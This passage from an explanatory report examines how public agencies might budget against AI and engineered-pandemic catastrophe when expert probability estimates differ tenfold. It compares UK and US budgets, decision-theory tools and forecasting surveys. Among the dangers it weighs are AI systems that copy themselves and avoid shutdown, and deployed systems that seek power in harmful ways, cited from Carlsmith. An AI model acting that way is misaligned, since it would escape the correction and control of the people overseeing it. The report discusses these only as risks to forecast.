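# How public agencies can budget against AI and biological catastrophe when probability estimates differ tenfold

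## The budget decision and the ideas it needs

Budgeting against catastrophe means planning public spending for events that are too rare to leave much useful record but could kill a great many people. In the 2020s, governments have spent money to guard against two such dangers, a severe pandemic, whether natural or engineered, and the failure or misuse of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which at the extreme could end in human extinction. A budget office's usual methods need a probability, and credible experts give probabilities for these events that differ by a factor of ten or more. An analyst using those methods will therefore recommend different budgets depending on which expert they consult.

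The British government made a decision of this kind in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative and a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. Of the £165 million, £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats. The other £65 million will go to surveillance and to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models, so the face value of the credits could exceed the initiative's £165 million in cash.

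The Treasury justified its £165 million security package by the need to make infrastructure and public services resilient and to give investors confidence. A budget analyst asking why the figure is not £50 million or £1 billion would also want to know how probable a catastrophe must be before £165 million is worth spending, and at what probability that amount starts to look too small.

### What the United States spends

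American budgets divide money unevenly between the two dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's base at $11 million and requests $16 million more, for a total of $27 million. The expanded centre would test AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, among other things. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the target as $28 million. The extra $1 million is probably an inflation adjustment that the submission counts separately, for NIST's whole AI budget.

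Biodefence money is hundreds of times larger. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the emergency arm of the US health department, develops, buys and stores medical products against pandemics and attacks. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* comes to $3,337 million, which is $355.5 million less than the year before. That puts 2026 at about $3,693 million, more than 300 times CAISI's base. The main lines, with CAISI for comparison, are these:

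| Budget line | 2026, $ million | 2027 request, $ million | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11 | 27 | Tests of advanced AI models |
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) | 1,050 | 654 | Late-stage development of countermeasures |
| Project BioShield | 850 | 725 | Purchase of countermeasures |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | Preparation for pandemic flu |
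| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938 | Storage of medicines and supplies |
| "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" | 10 | 327 | Mainly a reserve of drug ingredients |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | 240 | 0 | Readiness of hospitals for emergencies |

The names of budget lines can mislead. "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" appears to grow more than thirtyfold, but ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) shows that the increase would support a reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, part of an effort to make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers of ordinary essential medicines. About $105 million of BARDA's fall is salaries and expenses moving to a new administrative line. Excluding that transfer, BARDA's cut is about $290 million, and the stockpile shows no cut once the same adjustment is made. Someone adding up lines by their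 titles would think that pandemic preparedness was expanding, when the budgets for developing and buying countermeasures were shrinking.

Those are requests, and Congress had not settled the 2027 budget when the fiscal year began in October. President Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). The *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) keeps agencies spending at 2026 rates until 11 December and, with some exceptions, bars them from starting activities that had no funding in 2026. The 2026 column therefore describes actual policy as of early December 2026.

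The British and American sums are not directly comparable, because the British figure is a package and the American one is an annual budget. But even if the Treasury spread its £120 million over four years, the yearly addition to the AI Security Institute would exceed CAISI's entire requested budget.

Neither sum comes with an estimate of how much it would improve safety. NIST measures the effect of the extra CAISI money by the number of published reports on advanced models, which would be eight in 2027 with the increase and four without it. ASPR tracks, among other things, the accuracy of the stockpile's inventory. These are sensible ways to check that an agency is doing its work, but they don't measure how far the chance of a catastrophe has fallen or how many fewer people would die in one.

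### From a probability to a decision

The standard starting point is *expected value*, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £1 billion has an expected cost of £1 million.

Because much of the harm in a pandemic is loss of life, the calculation also needs a price for changes in the risk of death. Governments use the *value of a statistical life*, the amount they assign to small reductions in many people's risk of death that together avert one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay £2 million to avert one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. This is a price for small risks across a population, not for a particular person's life.

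With these two ideas an analyst can make a first pass at the £165 million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an engineered pandemic would kill 100,000 people in Britain. At £2 million each, that is a loss of £200 billion. Suppose also that the initiative removes a tenth of the expected loss. Its benefit is then £20 billion multiplied by the probability that such a pandemic would otherwise strike during the years the initiative covers:

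benefit = £20 billion × *p*

The initiative's expected benefit equals its cost when *p* is 0.825%, or about 1 in 120. This is the *break-even probability*, above which expected benefit exceeds cost. Two experts who disagree only about *p* can therefore reach opposite decisions. One who puts the pandemic at 3% values the initiative at £600 million and would fund it, while one who puts it at 0.3% values it at £60 million and would refuse.

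The break-even probability should not be read as precise, because the assumption that the initiative would remove a tenth of the expected loss matters as much to the decision as the probability of catastrophe. If the initiative removed only a hundredth, the break-even probability would rise to 8.25% and both experts would refuse to fund it. Clearing the threshold also does not show that a larger programme would be better still. That depends on what the next £10 million would achieve, and models of how much to spend in total, such as the economist Charles Jones's model of spending against AI extinction risk, must assume how quickly the returns fall.

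The initiative could achieve its tenth through *prevention*, which is spending that makes a catastrophe less likely, or *resilience*, which is spending that reduces the damage if one happens. For example, a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. Halving either the chance or the death toll leaves 500. Doing both leaves 250 rather than zero, because the second measure halves only the 500 that remain after the first.

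CAISI's tests are mostly prevention, and a stockpile of medicines is resilience. The surveillance in the British package is harder to classify. Surveillance that stops an outbreak at fifty cases has prevented a catastrophe if catastrophes are defined by the number of deaths, but it has only limited the damage if a catastrophe starts when the pathogen is released. An analyst has to choose a definition before sorting the spending.

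Some methods of combining expert opinion use *odds* instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The two numbers are nearly equal when the probability is very small, but the gap between them widens as the probability grows.

### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

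All of this assumes that *p* is known. The economist Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that sometimes nobody can know it. In his example, a champagne producer knows from experience roughly what fraction of bottles will burst, and can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight called this risk. He used "uncertainty" for decisions so unlike earlier ones that there are no similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. Many economists now call this *ambiguity*, meaning that the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed.

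Road deaths are an example of risk in this sense, because transport ministries have decades of counts. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases, so it falls under ambiguity. Pandemics are somewhere between the two. We have records of natural pandemics, though few of the very worst, and those records are little help in estimating the threat from pathogens designed with tools that did not exist ten years ago.

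The distinction may not need to affect what anyone does. A government has to choose, and perhaps its choice will always look as if it had some probability in mind. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage made this idea rigorous by proving that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility (expected value, with outcomes measured by how good they are for the chooser) under a single set of probabilities.

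Daniel Ellsberg replied in 1961 with a thought experiment. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody discloses. Someone draws one ball, and a bet pays £100 or nothing according to its colour:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £0 | £0 | exactly 1/3 |
| B | £0 | £100 | £0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
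| C | £100 | £0 | £100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | £0 | £100 | £100 | exactly 2/3 |

Most people choose A over B, and most choose D over C. Each choice seems reasonable, but no single probability of black, *b*, can justify both. Preferring A to B makes sense only if red is more likely than black, which requires *b* to be below 1/3. The chance of winning is 1 − *b* with C and 2/3 with D, so preferring D to C makes sense only if *b* is above 1/3. If *b* is exactly 1/3, the person should be indifferent between the options in each pair.

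A and D both have known chances of winning. Ordinary caution about money does not explain the pattern, because every bet has the same two payoffs, and anyone who prefers £100 to nothing should want the higher chance of winning.

Savage's defenders regard the pattern as a mistake. Yellow pays the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so it gives no reason to prefer either bet in a pair. Without the yellow column, the two choices are identical. Ellsberg's side replies that yellow changes which bet has a known chance of winning, and that a sensible person may care about that. If a budget office must follow Savage's conditions, it has to settle on one probability, and the remaining work is to find a good one. Otherwise, it may keep the whole range of expert estimates and choose by a rule that uses the range.

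A person facing the urn can choose a bet with known chances. A government facing an engineered pandemic usually has no such option, because refusing to fund biosecurity is also a bet with unknown chances. A dislike of ambiguity therefore does not by itself settle whether to spend more or less.

### What official appraisal rules require

In Britain, departments must follow the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on judging the costs, benefits and risks of proposals, for significant spending. HM Treasury's web page for *The Green Book* (2013) lists the edition of 5 February 2026 as current and all earlier editions as withdrawn.

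HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* uses "risk" and "uncertainty" differently from Knight. Uncertainty means the assumptions in an appraisal "that are not fully known", and risk means the effect of that uncertainty on objectives. A chapter headed "risk" in a British business case may therefore contain a lot of what economists call ambiguity.

The Treasury tells analysts to give a central estimate and a range, and they may use an expected value as the central estimate. It acknowledges that estimating the necessary probabilities is "often challenging and subjective", and suggests using objective evidence, such as historical data on how many people use a service each day. Such data can help analysts estimate demand for a clinic, but none exist for an event that has never happened. The Treasury also tells analysts to consider tail risks, such as a potential pandemic, and warns that confidence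 intervals often do not capture them adequately.

Two of the recommended techniques can be used even when the probability is unknown. In *scenario analysis*, the analyst checks whether a proposal is value for money under several plausible futures. A *switching value* is the value that a key assumption would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money, and analysts must calculate switching values at least for the preferred option. When the assumption is the probability of catastrophe, the switching value is the break-even probability, so British analysts could report the 0.825% in the illustration above without deciding whether the 3% expert or the 0.3% expert is right. The Treasury also lists real options analysis, which values the freedom to change course later, but warns that it typically needs probabilities for the scenarios and can introduce "spurious accuracy".

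Some of the Green Book's general rules affect spending on catastrophes in ways its drafters may not have considered. Social value means value to UK residents, so the main calculation would not ordinarily include deaths abroad, even in a global disaster. Analysts may use benefit-cost ratios to compare options that serve the same objective, but not proposals with different objectives. If the government treats biosecurity and AI safety as separate objectives, analysts cannot use the ratios to divide money between them. A proposal whose measured benefits fall short of its costs may still be worth funding for benefits that analysts cannot price, such as national security, which is the Treasury's own example. The Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) presents this as part of a wider recognition that simple benefit-cost ratios cannot always capture decisions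 with uncertain, long-run effects.

In the United States, the best-known guidance is Circular A-4 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which covers regulations. Its companion, Circular A-94, is a closer match for a budget decision because it covers federal spending programmes. OMB issued A-4 in 2003 and published a full revision in November 2023, as Febrizio, Hay and Xie record in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A January 2025 executive order on deregulation directed OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 text, which, on the latest evidence, is the version in force in late 2026. Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that, at the time of writing, OMB had not rescinded the 2023 revision of A-94, although the two revised circulars closely resembled each other.

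Under the 2003 version of A-4, analysts should describe uncertain outcomes with probability distributions where the evidence allows. For rules with annual effects above $1 billion, they must do a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. They may ask experts for probabilities when data are lacking. Where the science is too unsettled even for that, they may present separate scenarios without saying how likely each is. The circular also provides for threshold analysis, which is closely related to the switching value, when analysts cannot quantify an important benefit.

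An analyst in either country can therefore put the 0.3% case and the 3% case side by side and show that the decision turns on which is nearer the truth. These techniques do not determine what to recommend next. Four methods offer an answer:

- Linear pooling combines the experts' estimates by taking the weighted arithmetic mean of their probabilities.
- Geometric pooling takes the weighted geometric mean of their odds and converts the result back to a probability.
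- Maxmin expected utility keeps a set of probabilities and selects the option whose expected utility is highest under the least favourable probability in the set.
- Robust decision making tests plans against many possible futures to find where each one fails, then selects a plan that does acceptably well across them.

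## Collecting estimates that measure the same thing

All four methods take a set of estimates and give meaningless results if the estimates are about different events. An analyst who averages a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100 with a 30% chance of a billion-dollar accident by 2030 gets 20%, which does not estimate the probability of any event. Before combining estimates, the analyst has to know what event each one is about, how severe the event must be to count, what period the estimate covers, and what the forecaster assumed about the rest of the world.

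### Estimates in public debate

AI researchers often give a "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The following examples look similar until one reads what each is a probability of:

| Who gave it | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | none stated |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | none stated | none stated |
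| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | none stated | none stated |
| 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey of AI researchers | at least 10% | an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | none stated | AI can outperform humans at every task |

Hubinger's remark comes from Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), and the others come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Only Hubinger's has both a clear event and a deadline. The survey figure is a share of respondents, but it is easy to misquote as a 38% chance of disaster.

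Estimates can change meaning as people repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes Amodei's view as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. His remark in the table has no deadline and would also cover a collapse that most people survive. An analyst should check his original words before using either version, because counting everyone as dead would overstate the loss if Amodei meant something broader.

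Harford describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts: tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is no use when the forecast is that everyone will die. The measure and the deadline still help a budget office, because they make two estimates comparable even if nobody will ever learn which was right.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

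The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave all its participants the same definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts on AI or other global dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Over four stages they worked in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote down their reasons. Nobody could score a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

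In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or reduced it to fewer than 5,000 people. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
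| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but for extinction by 2030 it is 200 times. Someone who mistakenly compared the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe with the experts' 3% for extinction would think that the groups nearly agreed.

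These figures are now history. The forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Even careful comparisons can list estimates of different things side by side. Hadshar lists the tournament's catastrophe figures beside the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% by 2070. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities: that people will be able to build sufficiently powerful AI systems (65%), that they will have strong incentives to deploy them (80%), that safe versions will be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones (40%), and that some deployed systems will then seek power in harmful ways (65%).

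0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last step is a harm such as more than $1 trillion of damage, which need not kill 10% of humanity, or even 1%. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% appears in the extinction row, although it covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential and runs to 2120. Hadshar explains both differences in footnotes, which someone copying the table into a briefing could easily leave out.

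The threshold matters even more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 AI experts took part in a Delphi survey, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and may then revise their answers. They judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. For 18 of the 24, they gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

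In the tournament, the AI experts had put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, about sixty times lower. Much of the difference probably comes from how "catastrophic" was defined. Saeri and colleagues included anything that caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or some other harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The tournament's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

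The financial threshold may be lower still. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, an analysis of how AI could help a lone attacker, treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, an outcome that counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study through financial loss alone could be about eighty times less harmful than one that only just qualified through deaths. MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* sets out the study's scale, which has ten categories of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms might not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

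The study also reports means, while the tournament reports medians. A few very high answers can pull a mean well above the typical answer. An analyst also cannot add the 24 probabilities, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. So the 21.5% is relevant to a budget for very costly AI incidents, but it should not be used to calculate extinction risk.

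The effect of severity is clearer within a single survey, because the forecasters come from the same panel. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), another Forecasting Research Institute project, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and a 2% chance that it would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by the same date.

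The superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability than the experts did, with a median of 70%. In the tournament they were therefore sceptical about the worst outcomes, not about AI in general.

No general formula converts an estimate for one severity into an estimate for another. The analyst would need to know how the forecaster thinks death tolls are distributed, and few forecasters say. It is better to ask forecasters for estimates at several severity thresholds from the start.

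### From many years to one

Budgets cover a year or a few years, while many forecasts of catastrophe run to 2050 or 2100. An analyst can convert between periods if the chance of catastrophe is the same in every year, given that none has happened yet. Avoiding catastrophe for *T* years then means avoiding it *T* times in a row. If *p* is the probability over the whole period and *r* the probability in one year, (1 − *r*)^*T* must equal 1 − *p*, so

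*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)

The tournament experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. About 78 years remained when they finished, so *r* is 1 − 0.88^(1/78), which is 0.16%, or about 1 in 600. The risk over ten years is 1.6%. Dividing 12% by 78 gives almost the same annual figure, 0.15%, because the probability is fairly small. With a 50% risk, division would give 0.64% a year, but the correct figure is 0.88%.

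But the experts did not believe the annual risk was constant. They put the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 0.35%, whereas a constant annual risk would imply about 1.3%.

Where forecasters have given figures for several dates, the analyst can calculate a separate annual chance of catastrophe for each interval. For example, the experts' figures imply a 0.9965 chance of reaching the end of 2030 without a catastrophe and a 0.95 chance of reaching the end of 2050 without one. The annual chance for 2031 to 2050 is therefore 1 − (0.95/0.9965)^(1/20), or 0.24%.

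The table below collects four sets of forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Two are from the tournament. The third is from Wave 9 of LEAP, where the median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. The fourth is from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the median forecast of four leading AI models. On 10 September 2026, those medians were 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% by the same years.

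| Forecasters | Annual chance to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | If constant to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| AI models (AIRO), 2026 | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

A constant annual rate approximates the LEAP experts' forecasts well, but it would overstate the tournament superforecasters' annual risk before 2030 more than twentyfold. The AI models' forecasts rise steeply even within the first few years. Their median for the next twelve months was only 0.01%, about a tenth of their average annual rate to 2030.

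These rates are rough because the median forecasts for 2030 and 2050 may come from different people, and possibly no one gave both. The table also doesn't show that experts became less worried about the long run between 2022 and 2026. The tournament and LEAP had different experts, and only about thirty AI experts answered the tournament's questions on AI risk.

An analyst should choose the period when the spending would change the risk, which may not be the period when the government pays. If a laboratory receives its money in 2027 but detects threats from 2029 to 2038, most of its benefit falls in the 2031–2050 column. The tournament's experts put the annual risk in that period at more than five times the annual risk in the years before it.

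### The pace of AI and its danger

Many forecasts depend on how quickly AI improves. In Wave 9 of LEAP, forecasters considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's chances of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity were as follows:

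| By | If progress is slow | No scenario assumed | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

For 2030, rapid progress multiplies the probability by about twelve. Two experts could therefore agree exactly on how dangerous AI would be at each pace and still report overall probabilities ten times apart. To see how, suppose for simplicity that these are the only two scenarios and that an expert gives the rapid one a probability of *q*. That expert's overall chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is

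(1 − *q*) × 0.08% + *q* × 1%

Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 1% chance arrives at an estimate of 0.09%, while someone who thinks it has a 90% chance arrives at 0.91%. This tenfold gap comes entirely from how fast they expect AI to advance.

However, two experts would have to be very confident to differ by that much. If one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it 80%, their overall estimates are 0.26% and 0.82%, only a threefold gap. For 2100, the estimates for the two scenarios differ only by a factor of five, so on these numbers no disagreement about the pace of progress could produce a tenfold gap over the century.

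To find out which kind of disagreement is present, an analyst should ask for the parts of an estimate as well as the total. A note by Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, shows that three numbers can be enough. One member gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, then put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not. The total is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. A reader who gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving can redo the sum and get 22.5%. Another member reported moving between 0.2% and 20%, so even one forecaster's estimates can differ a hundredfold.

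Probabilities for the pace of AI need the same care as probabilities of catastrophe. *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid, would also have answered 23%, so the number is not a safe value for *q*. The Institute later corrected the wording in its report.

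Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can mislead in a similar way. LEAP defines AGI as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April and May 2026, gives the median expert's date as 2050. That date assumes that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 40%, half of 80%, than 50%.

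The superforecasters gave almost the same answers to that survey: an 80% chance and a median date of 2047. If the two groups still disagree about catastrophe, different expectations about when AGI will arrive cannot explain much of that disagreement. For the catastrophe questions, the published summary of Wave 9 gives only the experts' median answer, and omits the superforecasters' answers and the spread among experts. Estimates for 2050 from the four AI models on AIRO range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

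A survey after the 2022 tournament tested this more directly by asking participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had previously given a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, and under this assumption their median rose to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Agreement about AGI therefore narrowed the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold, leaving most of it in place. The test is imperfect because participants could still disagree about when AGI would arrive, and arrival in 2030 leaves seventy dangerous years before 2100, compared with about thirty for arrival in 2069. The follow-up survey was also vaguer about what counted as extinction.

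Forecasters also make assumptions about what governments will do. In the Delphi study, the 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls to 12% if governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. A forecast that specifies no policy already includes whatever response the forecaster expects. If that response includes the programme under consideration, an analyst who applies the programme's benefits to the forecast will count them twice. No survey described here collected exactly the estimate a budget office needs, which is the probability of catastrophe if the government does everything it already plans to do but rejects the new programme.

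### Disagreement that definitions do not remove

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, asking 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to find out why they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were domain experts worried about AI, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. All 22 forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

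The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The two groups' estimates still differ by a factor of more than 150, which shows that a shared definition and weeks of discussion can leave a very large gap. Misunderstanding was probably not the cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers chose people for their disagreement, so the gap does not measure how far apart experts in general are.

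Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

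Some of this is still disagreement about pace, specifically about how long it takes to get from AI that can do most cognitive work to AI that runs the world. A forecast of "AGI by 2070" doesn't cover that period, so an analyst who wanted to separate pace from danger would have to ask about it too.

The groups also had different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants reasoned that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted in forecasting. Better survey questions would probably not remove differences like these.

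Near-term evidence might not remove these differences either. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

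The two sides came much closer on a different question. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. This question covered a longer period and added outcomes much milder than extinction, and either change could explain the closer estimates. The two sides may still disagree mostly about timing, as some people infer from these results.

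Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, and compared the optimistic ones with the pessimistic ones. The disagreements were mainly about forecasts and cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology and regarded human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how quickly AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

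Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but this evidence suggests that experts' estimates differ because they expect different things to happen, not because they value human survival differently. This is mildly good news for a budget office, since a probability is the wrong place to record a disagreement about values.

### Estimates for biological catastrophe

The main recent forecast for biology needs less conversion because it is already annual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters of the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test,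 which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar estimates.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. When the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the summary of the same study, states that language models have crossed the threshold.

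The relevant annual figure may now be 1.5%, because the 0.3% was an average over futures with and without the capability, and most forecasters thought the capability was years away. But a forecaster surprised by how soon AI passed the test might decide that passing it was weaker evidence of danger than they had supposed. A later trial of novices in a real laboratory is relevant to that judgment. The safeguards in force also matter, since the forecasters expected strong ones to remove most of the increase. For now, an analyst should record both figures with their conditions. Over a five-year programme, annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% amount to about 1.5% and 7.3%.

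Narrowing the event lowers the estimate. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only epidemics caused by a lone attacker and puts their annual probability at 0.15%. That might rise to 1.0% if AI enabled more science graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The paper equates this increase with 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Other forecasters may set a threshold of 100,000 deaths, but the average epidemic above it could kill far more, so multiplying the probability by 100,000 would understate the expected loss.

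Raising the severity lowers the estimate much further. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. An annual risk of 0.3%, held constant over the same 78 years, would add up to 21%. That is about 26 times higher, but both figures could be right because the 21% is for about 100,000 deaths and the 0.8% is for about 800 million.

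An engineered pandemic can also appear in both AI and biological risk estimates. If someone used AI to design the pathogen, one forecaster might count the pandemic as an AI catastrophe and another as a biological one. In Wave 9, some of LEAP's experts argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine, while others treated pandemics and other dangers as largely separate. A government that adds its AI and biological estimates together without checking for overlap may count the same deaths twice.

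Finally, the forecast of 100,000 deaths covers deaths in any country, while the illustration of Britain's £165 million package assumed 100,000 deaths in Britain alone. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people around the world in proportion to population, fewer than 1,000 of them would be in Britain, so a British analyst who used the 0.3% or the 1.5% in that illustration would also have to change the death toll.

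## Deciding how far to trust each estimate

Two forecasts of the same event over the same period can still differ tenfold, and a budget office then has to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. It can check their records on questions that are settled within months or a few years, such as elections, prices and AI test scores, but nobody has a record on human extinction. The analyst therefore has to judge how far skill at ordinary questions carries over to catastrophes.

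### What a record can show

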